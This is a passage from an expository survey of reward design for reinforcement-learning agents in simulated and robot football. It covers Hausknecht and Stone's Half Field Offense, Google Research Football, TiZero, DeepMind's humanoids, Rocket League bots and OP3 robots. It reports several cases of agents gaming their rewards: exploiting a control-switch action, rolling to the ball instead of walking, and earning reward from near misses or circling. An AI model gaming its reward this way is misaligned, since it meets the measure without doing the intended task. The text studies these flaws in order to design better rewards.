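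The reward departs further from the theorem when the episode ends. If the ball rolls out of play just beside the post, the player keeps nearly all the reward it earned for moving the ball there. Hausknecht and Stone reported a maximum possible reward of 11 in their 2016 experiments. The goal and the first-kick bonus make up 6 of this, and the distance terms make up the other 5 or so. A near miss can therefore earn almost 6 from the distance terms and the kick bonus, although its true reward is zero.

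This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy always dribbles the ball to the goal line but puts it just wide. Another scores in 40% of episodes and otherwise loses the ball near where it started, earning only the bonus. Ignoring discounting, the second policy earns 0.4 × 11 + 0.6 × 1 = 5 on average, less than the first policy's return of almost 6. On an empty goal this hardly matters, because a player that has brought the ball to the goal line can usually score and earn another 5.

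The player's final position also affects the return from a goal. After a long shot, the player ends the episode far from the ball, and the first term has deducted that distance. A player that dribbles the ball into the goal avoids the deduction. The reward therefore slightly favours dribbling over shooting from a distance, although discounting favours whichever is quicker.

Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee. But since Φ is negative everywhere else, the last step would then reward the player for all the remaining distance, even if it had kicked the ball out of play at the halfway line. The best policies would be unchanged, but an agent early in training might first learn to end episodes quickly, much as some of Müller and Kudenko's agents did. Adding a constant that makes Φ positive would turn this final reward into a penalty.

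### Training and results

A dense reward alone did not make the task learnable. DDPG's actor soon exceeded the limits on power and direction because the critic's gradient kept pushing it toward larger values. Hausknecht and Stone compared three remedies under the same reward, training two agents with each.

One remedy discarded the critic's adjustment to any setting that was already at its limit. The settings still went out of range, with some agents trying to dash at a power of 120, and one of the two agents became unstable. Another remedy passed each setting through a function that squashes any number into the permitted range. The settings stayed in range but got stuck at the extremes, so the agents repeated the same action with the same settings at every step. None of these four agents learned to approach the ball reliably or to score.

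The successful remedy, inverting gradients, multiplies the critic's suggested change to a setting p by

(p_max − p) / (p_max − p_min) for an increase, or (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min) for a decrease

At a dash power of 90, the method multiplies a suggested increase by 0.1. At 120, it multiplies the increase by −0.2, which lowers the power instead. Both agents trained with this method learned to score, and so did five more that Hausknecht and Stone trained.

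Each agent trained for three million steps, or about 20,000 episodes, which took three days on one graphics card. The agents learned in three phases, which followed the order of the reward terms. By about episode 1,500, they were collecting small rewards for approaching the ball. Between episodes 2,000 and 8,000, they learned to kick it towards the goal, and they began scoring around episode 10,000.

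Hausknecht and Stone then tested each of their seven agents for 100 episodes and compared them with the hand-coded player from Helios, the team that won the 2012 RoboCup 2D championship. The Helios player scored in 96% of episodes. Three of the agents did better, scoring in 98%, 99% and 100% of episodes, and the other four scored in between 80% and 96%. Six of the seven beat a simpler learner that chose among ready-made actions for moving, dribbling and shooting.

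The advantage over Helios is uncertain because the tests were short. A player whose true scoring rate matched Helios's 96.2% would score at least 98 times in 100 attempts about a quarter of the time, and all 100 times about 2% of the time. With seven agents, there were seven chances for a perfect score.

The learned players were also slower, taking 105 to 119 steps on average to score, compared with 72 for Helios. Hausknecht and Stone explained that their agents are "rewarded only for scoring" and have no real pressure to hurry. But their formula also rewards approaching the ball and moving it forward, and any discount factor below 1 creates some time pressure. At γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 5 is worth 2.42 at kick-off if the goal comes after 72 steps and 1.69 if it comes after 108. This pressure was evidently too weak, or the learning too imperfect, for the agents to match Helios's speed.

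### The same reward against a goalkeeper

Scoring past a goalkeeper was much harder, and the original method did not do it reliably. For this task, Hausknecht and Stone kept the reward but changed how the critic learned. They mixed DDPG's usual training target with G, the discounted return that actually followed in the episode:

y = β·G + (1 − β)·(r + γQ(s′, a′))

where a′ is the action that the actor would choose in s′. With β = 0.2, the trained player scored in all 100 test episodes against Helios's goalkeeper. Helios's own attacker scored in 81.4%. The agents that used only one kind of target never learned to score reliably, and neither did those with β = 0.8.

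Hausknecht and Stone had also made the start easier by giving the player the ball three-fifths of the way down the field. The maximum reward in this task was 6. The goal contributed 5, so the other terms could add only about 1, compared with 6 out of 11 in the empty-goal task. The easier start therefore also reduced what a player could earn by dribbling up to the goalkeeper and failing to score.

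### Faster algorithms with the same reward

*Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2018) kept the empty-goal reward but replaced DDPG with P-DQN. One network estimates the best settings for each type of action. A second network predicts the return of each action with those settings, and the player takes the action with the highest predicted return. An agent trained in about an hour on two ordinary processors, with 24 copies of the task running in parallel.

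Xiong and colleagues tested nine agents for 1,000 episodes each, and the agents scored in 97.9% to 99.7% of them. The agents needed 78 to 88 steps on average, much closer to Helios's 72. Xiong and colleagues attribute the quick goals to the discount factor, which is hard to reconcile with Hausknecht and Stone's view that their own agents had no reason to hurry. Xiong and colleagues also replaced inverting gradients with a simple penalty for settings outside the permitted range, so inverting gradients is not essential to learning from this reward. They ended training episodes if the player went 100 steps without kicking the ball, which saved time on hopeless attempts.

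Bester, James and Konidaris (2019), in *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces*, found a flaw in P-DQN. Its second network receives the settings for all the actions at once, so changing the power of a kick can change the predicted return of a turn. In a simple platform game, this sometimes led the agent to choose the wrong action. Their version, MP-DQN, runs the network once for each action, zeroing the other actions' settings each time.

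They trained 30 agents with each algorithm on the empty-goal task for 30,000 episodes each, then tested each agent for 1,000 episodes. The table compares their results with the earlier ones. The figures after ± are standard deviations across agents.

| Player | Agents | Scoring rate | Average steps to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helios (hand-coded) | – | 96% | 72 |
| DDPG, Hausknecht and Stone | 7 | 80% to 100% | 105 to 119 |
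| P-DQN, Xiong and colleagues | 9 | 97.9% to 99.7% | 78 to 88 |
| DDPG, Bester and colleagues | 30 | 87.5% ± 18.2 | 95 |
| P-DQN, Bester and colleagues | 30 | 88.3% ± 8.5 | 111 |
| MP-DQN, Bester and colleagues | 30 | 91.3% ± 7.0 | 99 |

With 30 agents, DDPG scored less often on average than in the original seven runs, and its results varied much more, despite 50% more training. P-DQN lost most of its advantage without parallel copies and another refinement to its network, and Bester and colleagues suspect that these had contributed much of its earlier success. An older algorithm, which used only ten of the state features and no neural network, never scored.

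Stable learning curves can also be misleading. *Hierarchical Approaches for Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (2018) reported that a method called PATRPO performed stably on the empty-goal task, while DDPG's performance varied widely. Bester and colleagues wrote that they left PATRPO out of their comparison because it fails to learn to score on that task.

### Two players

Hausknecht's thesis slides describe pairs of attacking agents that shared either part of their networks or their stored experience. Against one opponent, both kinds of pair scored reasonably often, but they attacked individually and did not learn to pass or cross the ball. When a single network controlled both players, it used only one of them. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement*, however, describes the solo scoring in these results as unreliable, and reports cooperative solutions in a similar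 task.

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Discrete-Continuous Hybrid Action Spaces*, gave their players more capable actions, such as dribbling to a chosen point, but still judged a reward for goals alone too sparse. They wrote separate rewards for attack and defence. Two attackers facing a goalkeeper earned reward for approaching the ball, moving it towards the goal and scoring. To discourage long shots, Fu and colleagues also penalised the attackers if the ball was outside the goal area and too far from both of them.

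When two attackers learned separately with P-DQN, they approached the ball, dribbled it somewhere and stopped without shooting. A reward for progress allows this because a player that stops keeps the reward it has already received. However, two new algorithms that coordinated the players' learning did much better with the same reward, so the reward alone does not explain the failure. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attackers that learned separately lacked information about their teammates.

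In defence, two players faced one attacker. They earned reward for approaching the ball and for a successful defence, and received a penalty whenever neither was in the goal area. In the coordinated pairs, one player guarded the goal while the other challenged for the ball. The separate learners tended to go to the same place, although the penalty gave them a reason to split up.

### Learning from goals alone

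Tafazzol, Fathi and colleagues (2021) returned to the empty-goal task in *Curious Exploration and Return-based Memory Restoration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* and removed every reward term except 5·goal. They kept DDPG with the mixed target at β = 0.2 but changed how the player explored and what it kept in memory.

Their system contains two policies, and only one controls the player at a time. The exploiting policy learns from goals alone, while the exploring policy looks for surprises. A third network tries to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, and the exploring policy's reward is the squared error of that prediction:

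curiosity reward = ‖P(sₜ, aₜ) − (sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁)‖²

As the predictor improves, familiar events stop producing a bonus, and the exploring policy has to find new ones. Because the bonus goes to a separate policy, it cannot divert the exploiting policy from scoring, which is the risk Ma and colleagues described.

At first, the exploring policy is in control. Tafazzol and colleagues reduce its share by a constant factor each time the player receives a positive reward, so a player that has never scored keeps exploring. Hausknecht and Stone had instead reduced random exploration on a fixed schedule over the first 10,000 updates.

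The prediction error spiked twice during training. The first spike came when the player began to interact with the ball, because the network could not yet predict how the ball would move after a kick. The second came with the first goal. The network also predicts rewards, so the unexpected goal reward increased the prediction error, which led the exploring policy to seek more goals.

Goals were still rare, and DDPG learns from a memory of limited size that normally discards its oldest entries. The few useful experiences could therefore disappear before the player had learned much from them. In Return-based Memory Restoration, the system discards the oldest entry only with probability

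f = e^(−α·return)

where the return is the discounted reward that followed that moment in its episode, and α is 1. Otherwise, the entry goes to the back of the queue. An entry from an episode without a goal has a return of zero, so the system always discards it. The final step before a goal has a return of 5 and a probability of only 0.7%. If γ is 0.99, a moment 100 steps before the goal has a return of 1.83 and a probability of 16%.

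Each agent trained for 50,000 episodes and then played 1,000 test episodes. Training took almost six hours on one graphics card. The results table lists five runs for each method, although the text mentions three.

| Method, trained on goals alone | Average scoring rate | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0% | 0% |
| DDPG with curiosity | 91.9% | 85.8% to 97.8% |
| DDPG with curiosity and selective memory | 97.8% | 96.3% to 98.9% |

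Plain DDPG never scored, confirming what Hausknecht and Stone found with a goal-only reward. Curiosity produced most of the improvement, and the selective memory made learning faster and the results more consistent. The best version scored about as often as Xiong and colleagues' agents had with the handwritten reward, but it used two and a half times as many training episodes as Hausknecht and Stone had.

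Hausknecht had found another way to use a sparse goal reward in his thesis. His agents practised moving to the ball and kicking it towards the goal as separate tasks with dense rewards, then reused both skills in a task that rewarded only goals. They needed both practice tasks and forgot the earlier skills unless they kept practising them. The designer still had to write rewards for the practice tasks, a step that Tafazzol and colleagues avoided.

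Their success may depend on the empty goal. A learner that seeks prediction errors can get stuck on anything that stays unpredictable, such as static on a television. An empty pitch has little that stays unpredictable, but Tafazzol and colleagues warn that getting stuck may become a problem in more complex situations where other agents behave randomly.

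## Team football in simulation

Tafazzol and colleagues' player could learn from goals alone because the goal was empty. Goals are much rarer against a full team. In *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023), two hand-written teams averaged only 0.73 and 0.64 goals per simulated match of 3,000 steps, and an untrained team scores far less often.

A team also makes credit assignment harder. If all ten outfield players receive a reward of 1 for a goal, a policy gradient weights every player's actions by the same return, including those of a defender who stood still. If the players' contributions vary independently and by equal amounts, each player accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the return, so it takes about ten times as many matches to find out whether a change in one player's behaviour helped.

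*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) describes another problem with shared rewards, which Hausknecht had observed in Half Field Offense. Once one player has learned to play reasonably well, its teammate's clumsy experiments interfere and reduce the team's reward, so the teammate stops experimenting. Rewarding only the scorer would avoid this, but the player who made the pass would then receive nothing.

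### Goals alone or goals with checkpoints

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk et al., 2019) introduced a simulator for full 11-a-side matches, with offsides, corners and yellow cards. A match lasts five minutes at ten steps per second. By default, the policy controls one player at a time, always the one with the ball when its team has possession. Simple scripts move the teammates, and a scripted bot of adjustable difficulty plays the opponents. The policy chooses among 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing and shooting.

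The designers also tried an action that switched control to another player in defence. Policies exploited it to return their players to scripted control, so the designers removed it.

The simulator offers two rewards. The scoring reward is 1 for a goal and −1 for conceding one. The checkpoint reward adds a bonus for taking the ball upfield. It divides the opponents' half into ten regions by distance from their goal, and the team receives 0.1 the first time in an episode that it has the ball in each region, up to a total of 1. If the team scores before reaching all ten regions, it receives the rest of the bonus with the goal, so a goal from a long shot still earns the full bonus.

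A team therefore cannot collect the bonus repeatedly by running in and out of a region. Once it has scored, it has collected every checkpoint, and its reward for the rest of the match depends on goals alone. The bonus can still misrank results. Ignoring discounting, a team that visits all ten regions but loses 1–0 receives a total of 0, the same as a team that never leaves its own half in a goalless draw.

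Kurach and colleagues trained PPO, IMPALA and Ape-X DQN with each reward. IMPALA is a policy-gradient method that collects experience from hundreds of parallel workers, and Ape-X DQN is a version of DQN that also collects experience in parallel. The table gives the average goal difference per match over five runs, with the scoring reward first and the checkpoint reward second.

| Algorithm and training steps | Easy | Medium | Hard |
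|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million | 0.05 / 6.23 | −0.74 / 0.38 | −1.32 / −1.25 |
| PPO, 50 million | 0.09 / 8.71 | −0.84 / 1.11 | −1.39 / −0.75 |
| IMPALA, 20 million | −0.01 / −1.00 | −0.89 / −1.86 | −1.38 / −2.24 |
| IMPALA, 500 million | 5.14 / 12.83 | −0.36 / 5.54 | −0.47 / 3.15 |
| DQN, 20 million | −1.17 / −1.15 | −1.63 / −2.04 | −2.12 / −2.22 |
| DQN, 500 million | 8.16 / 7.06 | 2.01 / 2.18 | 0.27 / 1.20 |

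The checkpoints greatly helped PPO on the easy level, where 50 million steps (about 17,000 matches) of training with the scoring reward gave it almost no advantage over the bot. They also greatly helped IMPALA, but only after long training; at 20 million steps, it did worse with them at every level. DQN gained little, and on the easy level it did slightly better without them.

The discount factor may be part of the reason. Kurach and colleagues tuned each algorithm separately for each reward, and arrived at γ = 0.999 for DQN and 0.993 for IMPALA. A goal 500 steps ahead keeps 61% of its value for DQN but only 3% for IMPALA, so IMPALA had more to gain from intermediate rewards.

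Kurach and colleagues conclude that a positive score on the hard level requires the checkpoint reward. DQN scored 0.27 without it in their experiments, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.56, so this score is hard to distinguish from zero.

The choice of reward mattered much less in short drills. PPO and IMPALA solved the empty-goal drills within a million steps under either reward, and results in the harder drills differed only slightly between the two rewards. Most of these drills start with the ball much closer to a possible shot than it is at kick-off, so the scoring reward is less sparse.

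In one drill, three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper, and the policy controlled either one attacker or all three. Controlling one gave the better average score after 5 million steps (0.38 against 0.26), but controlling all three was better after 50 million (0.86 against 0.68).

### Ten learned players

TiZero controls all ten outfield players in a full match and leaves only the goalkeeper to a script. The players share one network, which receives each player's identity as an input. Lin and colleagues kept the reward of ±1 for goals and added four terms, which every player on the team receives equally:

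| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The team has the ball | 0.0001 per step |
| Successful pass before a goal | 0.05 |
| Teammates crowd together | −0.001 |
| A player leaves the pitch | −0.001 |

Possession for an entire match is worth only 0.3 points, but 20 rewarded passes are worth as much as a goal. If the crowding penalty applies at every step, a team that never spreads out loses 3 points per match. Unlike the checkpoint bonus, the passing reward has no stated cap, so two defenders might keep earning it by passing back and forth. Lin and colleagues made the rewards zero-sum, so whatever one team earns, the other loses. This at least removes any incentive for two teams in self-play to take turns passing harmlessly.

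To address the sparsity of goals, training combined the added reward terms with an initial curriculum of ten levels. The easiest level placed the players and the ball near the opponents' goal and made the opponents slow and quick to tire. At each new level, the team played against a copy of itself from the previous level.

After the curriculum, the team played against a growing pool of its earlier versions. Kurach and colleagues had shown that training against a single opponent is not enough. They trained one agent to beat the built-in bot by 4.25 goals per match, then trained another against a frozen copy of the first. The second agent beat the first by 11.93 goals but lost narrowly to the bot. TiZero's training therefore alternated between recent opponents and the whole pool. When drawing from the whole pool, it weighted each opponent by (1 − p)², where p is TiZero's chance of winning,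 so an opponent that TiZero beat half the time was 25 times as likely to appear as one it beat 90% of the time.

TiZero trained without demonstrations for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards. The curriculum brought it almost to the level of the hard built-in bot, and self-play took it well beyond that level. Against a range of opponents it won 85% of its matches, compared with 54% for TiKick, the strongest earlier system, which had learned from recorded matches.

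Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses variants of these rewards. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) adopts TiZero's reward terms for 11-a-side matches but applies the crowding penalty separately to each pair of players who are too close, at 0.00002 per pair. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces a fixed shaping reward with one that changes during training. A model that processes images and text selects which skill to encourage next, and in one example it switches the encouraged skill from attacking to keeping formation.

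Other recent papers use the small drills. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards only goals in the three-attacker drill and two counter-attack drills. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the checkpoint rewards in a drill where a lone attacker must get past defenders and a goalkeeper. An episode of this drill earns at most 2 points and ends if the attacker loses the ball. As with Hausknecht and Stone's reward, the attacker can earn a lot without scoring, because it gets 1 point for visiting all ten regions even if it then loses the ball.

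*SLICR* (2026) uses a similar drill but guides its learner with logical formulas, and it uses the simulator's default reward for the method it compares against. It also trains the defending teams, which receive 1 for winning the ball and −1 for conceding. A further reward, weighted by 0.001 at each step, encourages different styles of defence.

### Reward weights that evolve

Choosing reward weights by hand is difficult because a weight that helps a beginner may hold back a good team. Liu and colleagues at DeepMind let the weights change during training in their two-a-side game. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and can drive forwards or backwards, turn and jump. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

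Each agent learns from a weighted sum of four rewards: one for scoring, a penalty for conceding, one for the player's speed towards the ball, and one for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Each reward j has its own weight αⱼ and discount factor γⱼ, so the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ over rewards αⱼ · Σ over steps γⱼᵗ rⱼ(t)

The separate discount factors let an agent plan far ahead for goals while treating a run to the ball as a short-term matter.

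The reward for running to the ball has the same flaw as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward. A player can collect it repeatedly by backing off and approaching again. Liu and colleagues' method of selecting agents protects against this because it depends only on match results. They train 32 agents at once and draw four at random for each match. If an agent's expected win rate against another chosen agent falls below 47%, it copies that agent's network and reward settings, with random changes to the settings. An agent that keeps collecting the shaping reward but loses matches is therefore eventually replaced.

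The dense rewards soon enabled agents to beat a randomly moving opponent. The weight on the reward for running to the ball then fell quickly, and that reward's discount factor came to favour short-term returns. The discount factors for goals and the ball's progress moved towards longer horizons. The weight on conceding fell almost to zero at first, then rose again late in training, after the agents had learned to attack.

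Separate discount factors made learning faster. Agents with them reached an average advantage of 0.2 goals after 15 billion steps, while similar agents without them took 35 billion but eventually did better against the main test opponents.

The agents' behaviour changed along with the weights. At first, both teammates rushed to the ball, but later they spread out. Passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over the same distance, although the total number of passes stayed about the same. Liu and colleagues tested one agent in a situation that favoured a pass, with both opponents in the middle and a teammate free on one side. After 5 billion steps, the agent always tried to dribble. After 80 billion, it looked for its teammate, and one such pair exchanged passes to get around the opponents.

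### Movement, drills and matches

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) trains players that have human-like bodies with 56 controllable joint movements. A player has to stay upright before it can chase a ball, so the paper splits the learning into three stages.

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues taught simulated players to move using 105 minutes of motion capture of people playing football. They cut the recordings into clips of four to eight seconds and trained a separate policy to imitate each clip. They then combined these policies into one motor module, which converts 60 numbers describing an intended movement into joint commands. Later stages control only those 60 numbers. Setting them at random produces something like human movement, unlike sending random commands to the joints.

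In the second stage, the players learned four drills: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. The true reward for shooting depended only on whether the ball reached the goal, and a shaping reward rewarded the player for moving towards the ball. Liu and colleagues then trained another set of policies to imitate the expert policies from the drills without seeing the targets. The dribbling policy, for example, favours dribbling in any direction.

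The third stage was two-a-side matches, with the same kind of evolving weights as before and 16 agents in each population. The rewards again covered goals, running to the ball and moving the ball towards the goal. A penalty also discouraged movements that differed from all four drills. It measured how far the player's policy π was from a weighted mixture of the drill policies μᵢ:

penalty = KL(π ‖ Σ βᵢμᵢ) ≤ KL(π ‖ μᵢ) + log(1/βᵢ)

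KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the weights βᵢ add up to 1. The inequality holds for every drill i. With four equal weights, a player that exactly matches one drill has a penalty of at most log 4, or about 1.39, however different the other drills are. It can therefore switch from running to shooting without a large penalty.

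Liu and colleagues measured teamwork throughout six weeks of training. One measure, division of labour, is the share of time in which only one of the two teammates is within two metres of the ball. It fell during the first day, as both players chased the ball, and later rose above 85%. By the end, 6% of touches were passes of at least five metres, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than ten metres.

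They also measured how much a player's actions changed when they moved the ball or another player. After about five hours of training, the ball had 40 times as much influence as the teammate, but by the end of training this ratio was below five. In a test where a teammate waited on one wing, the player with the ball kicked it towards that side 60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

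Players needed both the dense rewards and the drills to play well. Those trained with the drills but rewarded only for goals learned to score, though they moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. In two of the three populations trained without the drill policies, players rolled across the pitch. In the third, they ran but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands.

### Many reward terms in car football

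Rocket League is a video game in which teams of cars push a large ball into a goal. In *Lucy-SKG*, Moschopoulos, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train an agent to play it. The paper's appendix lists twelve reward terms, including 10 for a goal, −3 for conceding, 1.5 for a shot and 0.05 for touching the ball. Five of the terms are potentials, and the agent receives the changes in their values as shaping rewards.

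Moschopoulos and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping formula because small improvements produced negative rewards when γ was lower, the same problem described earlier for a car's progress along its route. With this change, the shaping guarantee no longer holds exactly if the learner discounts future rewards.

The main change was to multiply some scores instead of adding them. If a car is well lined up with the ball and the goal (0.9) but far from the ball (0.1), the average of the two scores is 0.5, but the combined reward is the square root of their product, 0.3. A car that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5 either way. The combined reward therefore favours doing both things at once over maximising one of them. If any score is negative, the combined reward is negative.

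Each player also shares rewards with its team, keeping 70% of its own reward and receiving 30% of the team average, minus the opponents' average. If only the scorer receives the 10 points for a goal, then in a two-player team the scorer gets 8.5 and the teammate 1.5, before subtracting the opponents' average. The teammate earns something for a pass that leads to a goal, but much less than for scoring.

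After a billion training steps each, Lucy-SKG beat Necto, the 2022 champion among Rocket League bots, by 300 goals to 54. The ablation compared versions of the agents directly:

| Change | Goals with the change, against without |
|---|---|
| Lucy-SKG's reward instead of Necto's, in Lucy's network | 300–158 |
| The same change in Necto's network | 300–220 |
| Extra tasks of predicting rewards and reconstructing observations | 300–73 |
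| The agent's last five actions as an additional input | 300–4 |

The new reward helped both networks, but less than the other changes did. Moschopoulos and colleagues replaced the whole reward at once, so their results do not show which terms produced the gain. They acknowledge that agents with this much training do not yet challenge human players.

### Do rewards for the ball discourage passing?

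Rewarding every player for running to the ball discourages passing, because a player who kicks the ball ahead and chases it keeps collecting the reward, while one who waits in space for a pass gets none. This fits the early crowding in both DeepMind games. The crowding faded as training continued, and in the two-a-side game it faded while the weight on the reward for running to the ball was falling.

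A reward for moving the ball towards the goal can discourage useful backward passes when the agent's horizon is short. If the reward is one point per metre gained and minus one per metre lost, a ten-metre backward pass loses 10 points. Regaining that distance 30 steps later has a discounted value of 7.4 points at γ = 0.99 but only 0.4 at γ = 0.9, even if the pass opened the way to goal. The longer horizons that evolved in the two-a-side game reduce this bias.

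Liu and colleagues also tried to reward the humanoids' teamwork directly, training further populations with one additional reward for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for controlling more of the pitch. These teams played worse than those with the simpler rewards. Most measures of their behaviour were similar, but the ball's average speed towards the goal was about 30% lower. A population of only 16 agents may also have been too small for evolution to tune the larger number of reward weights well.

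TiZero received a reward for passing, and it passed more than its rivals. But across the systems Lin and colleagues compared, those that passed more did not generally win more. The last column below shows average assists divided by average goals.

| System | Matches won | Goals per match | Passes per match | Assists per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 3.42 | 19.2 | 0.38 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 1.79 | 7.0 | 0.34 |
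| JiDi_3rd | 43.0% | 1.43 | 4.0 | 0.24 |
| WeKick | 26.8% | 0.88 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| Rule-based 1 | 23.1% | 0.73 | 7.3 | 0.38 |
| Rule-based 2 | 22.7% | 0.64 | 7.5 | 0.34 |
| Built-in bot, hard | 15.6% | 0.52 | 11.5 | 0.38 |

The built-in bot passed more than any system except TiZero but won the fewest matches, while JiDi_3rd passed the least and came third. TiZero had the most assists per match, but the share of its goals that came from assists was no higher than the built-in bot's. Lin and colleagues also did not test the reward terms separately in their main experiments, so TiZero's success does not show that rewarding passes wins matches.

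The case for rewarding the ball's progress is stronger, because the checkpoint reward turned several losing agents into winning ones. It is less clear whether the reward reduces passing, because the humanoids trained on goals alone could barely move around the pitch, so they don't show how a competent team would pass without it.

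## Matches with small humanoid robots

The simulated humanoids could fall repeatedly without damage, but physical robots wear out and cannot practise for years. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023, published in *Science Robotics* in 2024), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues therefore trained their robots entirely in simulation, with a reward that also discouraged movements likely to damage them.

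The Robotis OP3 robot is 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. Two of them play against each other on a pitch 5 metres long and 4 metres wide, with ramps at the edges that return the ball. A motion capture system uses cameras around the pitch to track markers and gives each robot the positions of the ball and the opponent. Forty times a second, the policy combines these positions with the robot's joint angles and balance sensor readings and outputs a target angle for every joint. A match ends at the first goal or after 50 seconds.

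### Two teachers and one player

Haarnoja and colleagues first trained two policies, which then served as teachers. One learned to score against an untrained opponent, which fell over almost immediately and stayed down. Training episodes for this policy ended if the learning robot fell or left the pitch, so the policy never had to learn to get up.

The other teacher learned only how to stand up. Haarnoja and colleagues took key poses from the robot manufacturer's scripted routine for standing up and rewarded the policy for matching target poses between them. The reward is the product of two scores, one for the joint angles and one for the tilt of the body, each equal to 1 for a perfect match. The printed formula has a minus sign in front of the product, which would reward the robot for missing the pose, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

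In the second stage, a new policy learned to play whole matches, starting each one on its front, on its back or standing. At first it mostly imitated the teachers. In each state, training maximised

(1 − λ) · E[Q(s, a)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_teacher)

where Q is the predicted return and KL again measures how far two policies differ. The teacher was the scoring policy if the robot was upright and the getting-up policy otherwise. Each teacher had its own λ, which rose towards 1 while the player's predicted return was below a set threshold and fell to 0 once the return exceeded it. The player could therefore improve on its teachers and learn its own transitions between getting up, walking and kicking.

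The match policy trained against earlier copies of itself, drawn from the first quarter of the saved versions. Together, the three policies trained for about two and a half years of simulated time. With many simulations running in parallel, this took 14 hours for getting up, 158 for scoring and 68 for matches.

### The reward terms

The table groups the reward terms by purpose. The getting-up teacher had only its pose reward, with a weight of 1.

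| Purpose | Term | Weight, scoring teacher | Weight, match player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match outcome | Goal scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Match outcome | Penalty for a goal conceded | 0 | 1,000 |
| Guidance | Forward speed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guidance | Speed towards the ball | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Guidance | Penalty for moving towards an opponent within 1 metre | 1 | 1 |
| Guidance | Penalty for being on the ground, off the pitch or in the goal area | – | 0.5 |
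| Protection of the hardware | Upright posture | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| Protection of the hardware | Penalty for torque at the knees | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two guidance penalties also act as rules of the game, since they discourage fouls and leaving the pitch. The match player receives no positive rewards, even for scoring, while it is on the ground, off the pitch or in the goal area.

Goals have by far the largest weight, but discounting quickly reduces their value. At γ = 0.99 and 40 steps a second, a goal ten seconds away is worth 18 points instead of 1,000, and one 15 seconds away is worth 2.4. Walking forward at 0.5 metres per second without stopping is worth 5. The critic can only predict values between −150 and 150. If training uses the weights exactly as listed, this range caps the value of a goal at 150, and a goal ten seconds away is then worth less than 3. The speed terms therefore matter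 a good deal when the robot is far from scoring.

Neither speed term is potential-based, so a robot could collect reward by walking in circles, as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle did. The penalty for approaching an opponent equals the cosine of the angle between the player's direction of movement and the direction of the opponent, so it becomes negative, and therefore a reward, when the player walks away. Unless the program sets negative values to zero, a robot could gain reward overall by approaching quickly and retreating slowly. Haarnoja and colleagues do not report either behaviour.

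### Why the robots needed protective terms

Early policies learned violent strides and kicks, and the impact of the foot on the ground or the ball stressed the knees enough to break gears. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added a penalty for knee torque that applied only to peaks above 5 newton-metres, so that ordinary steps would not be penalized.

The policies also made the robots lean forward as they walked. This made them faster in simulation, but the real robots often fell on their faces. The posture reward is at its maximum when the robot tilts by less than 11.5 degrees and zero when it tilts by more than about 23 degrees. With both reward terms, the robots rarely broke their knee gears and still played well.

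Gears do not break in the simulator, and the forward lean did not cause the same falls there, so neither fault lowered the return. The protective reward terms account for harms that the simulation leaves out. Unlike potential-based shaping, they are meant to change which policy is best.

Haarnoja and colleagues did not test the policies with each protective term removed, so the evidence for these terms is their account of the broken gears and the falls. They found that the reward alone was not enough for real robots. They also varied the simulated robot's weight, the floor friction and the sensor delays between episodes, and pushed the robot at random every one to three seconds. Without the variation and pushes, the real robots fell every step or two and could not score.

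### What happens without the teachers

When Haarnoja and colleagues removed the teachers and rewarded only goals scored and conceded, the agents learned to roll to the ball and knock it in with a leg. Untrained players could evidently find this reward, unlike the players in Half Field Offense. The small pitch and the ramps probably helped. The agents rolled because the reward did not require them to stand up and rolling was easier to discover than walking.

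With the full reward but still no teachers, the agents learned to get up and then stood still. They never walked or scored, despite the rewards for walking forward and towards the ball. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that learning to get up and play at the same time made exploration too difficult.

The weights help explain why the agents stopped at standing. An agent that lies on the ground indefinitely has a discounted return of −50, while one that stands still earns 2 from the posture term, so standing up gains 52 points. Walking steadily would add only about 5 more, and an agent that is just learning to walk will probably fall. It loses about 17 points if it spends one second on the ground, so standing still is better until it can walk without falling often. The teachers get the player past this point because it starts by imitating a policy that already walks.

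Haarnoja and colleagues also removed the speed rewards while keeping the rest of the training. Without the reward for forward speed, the scoring teacher learned nothing and the match player learned less well. Without the reward for speed towards the ball, the scoring teacher learned more slowly at first but finished slightly better, while the match player finished slightly worse. Reducing the weight on forward speed had the same effect on the scoring teacher. DeepMind had dealt with this trade-off in its simulated games by letting such weights evolve.

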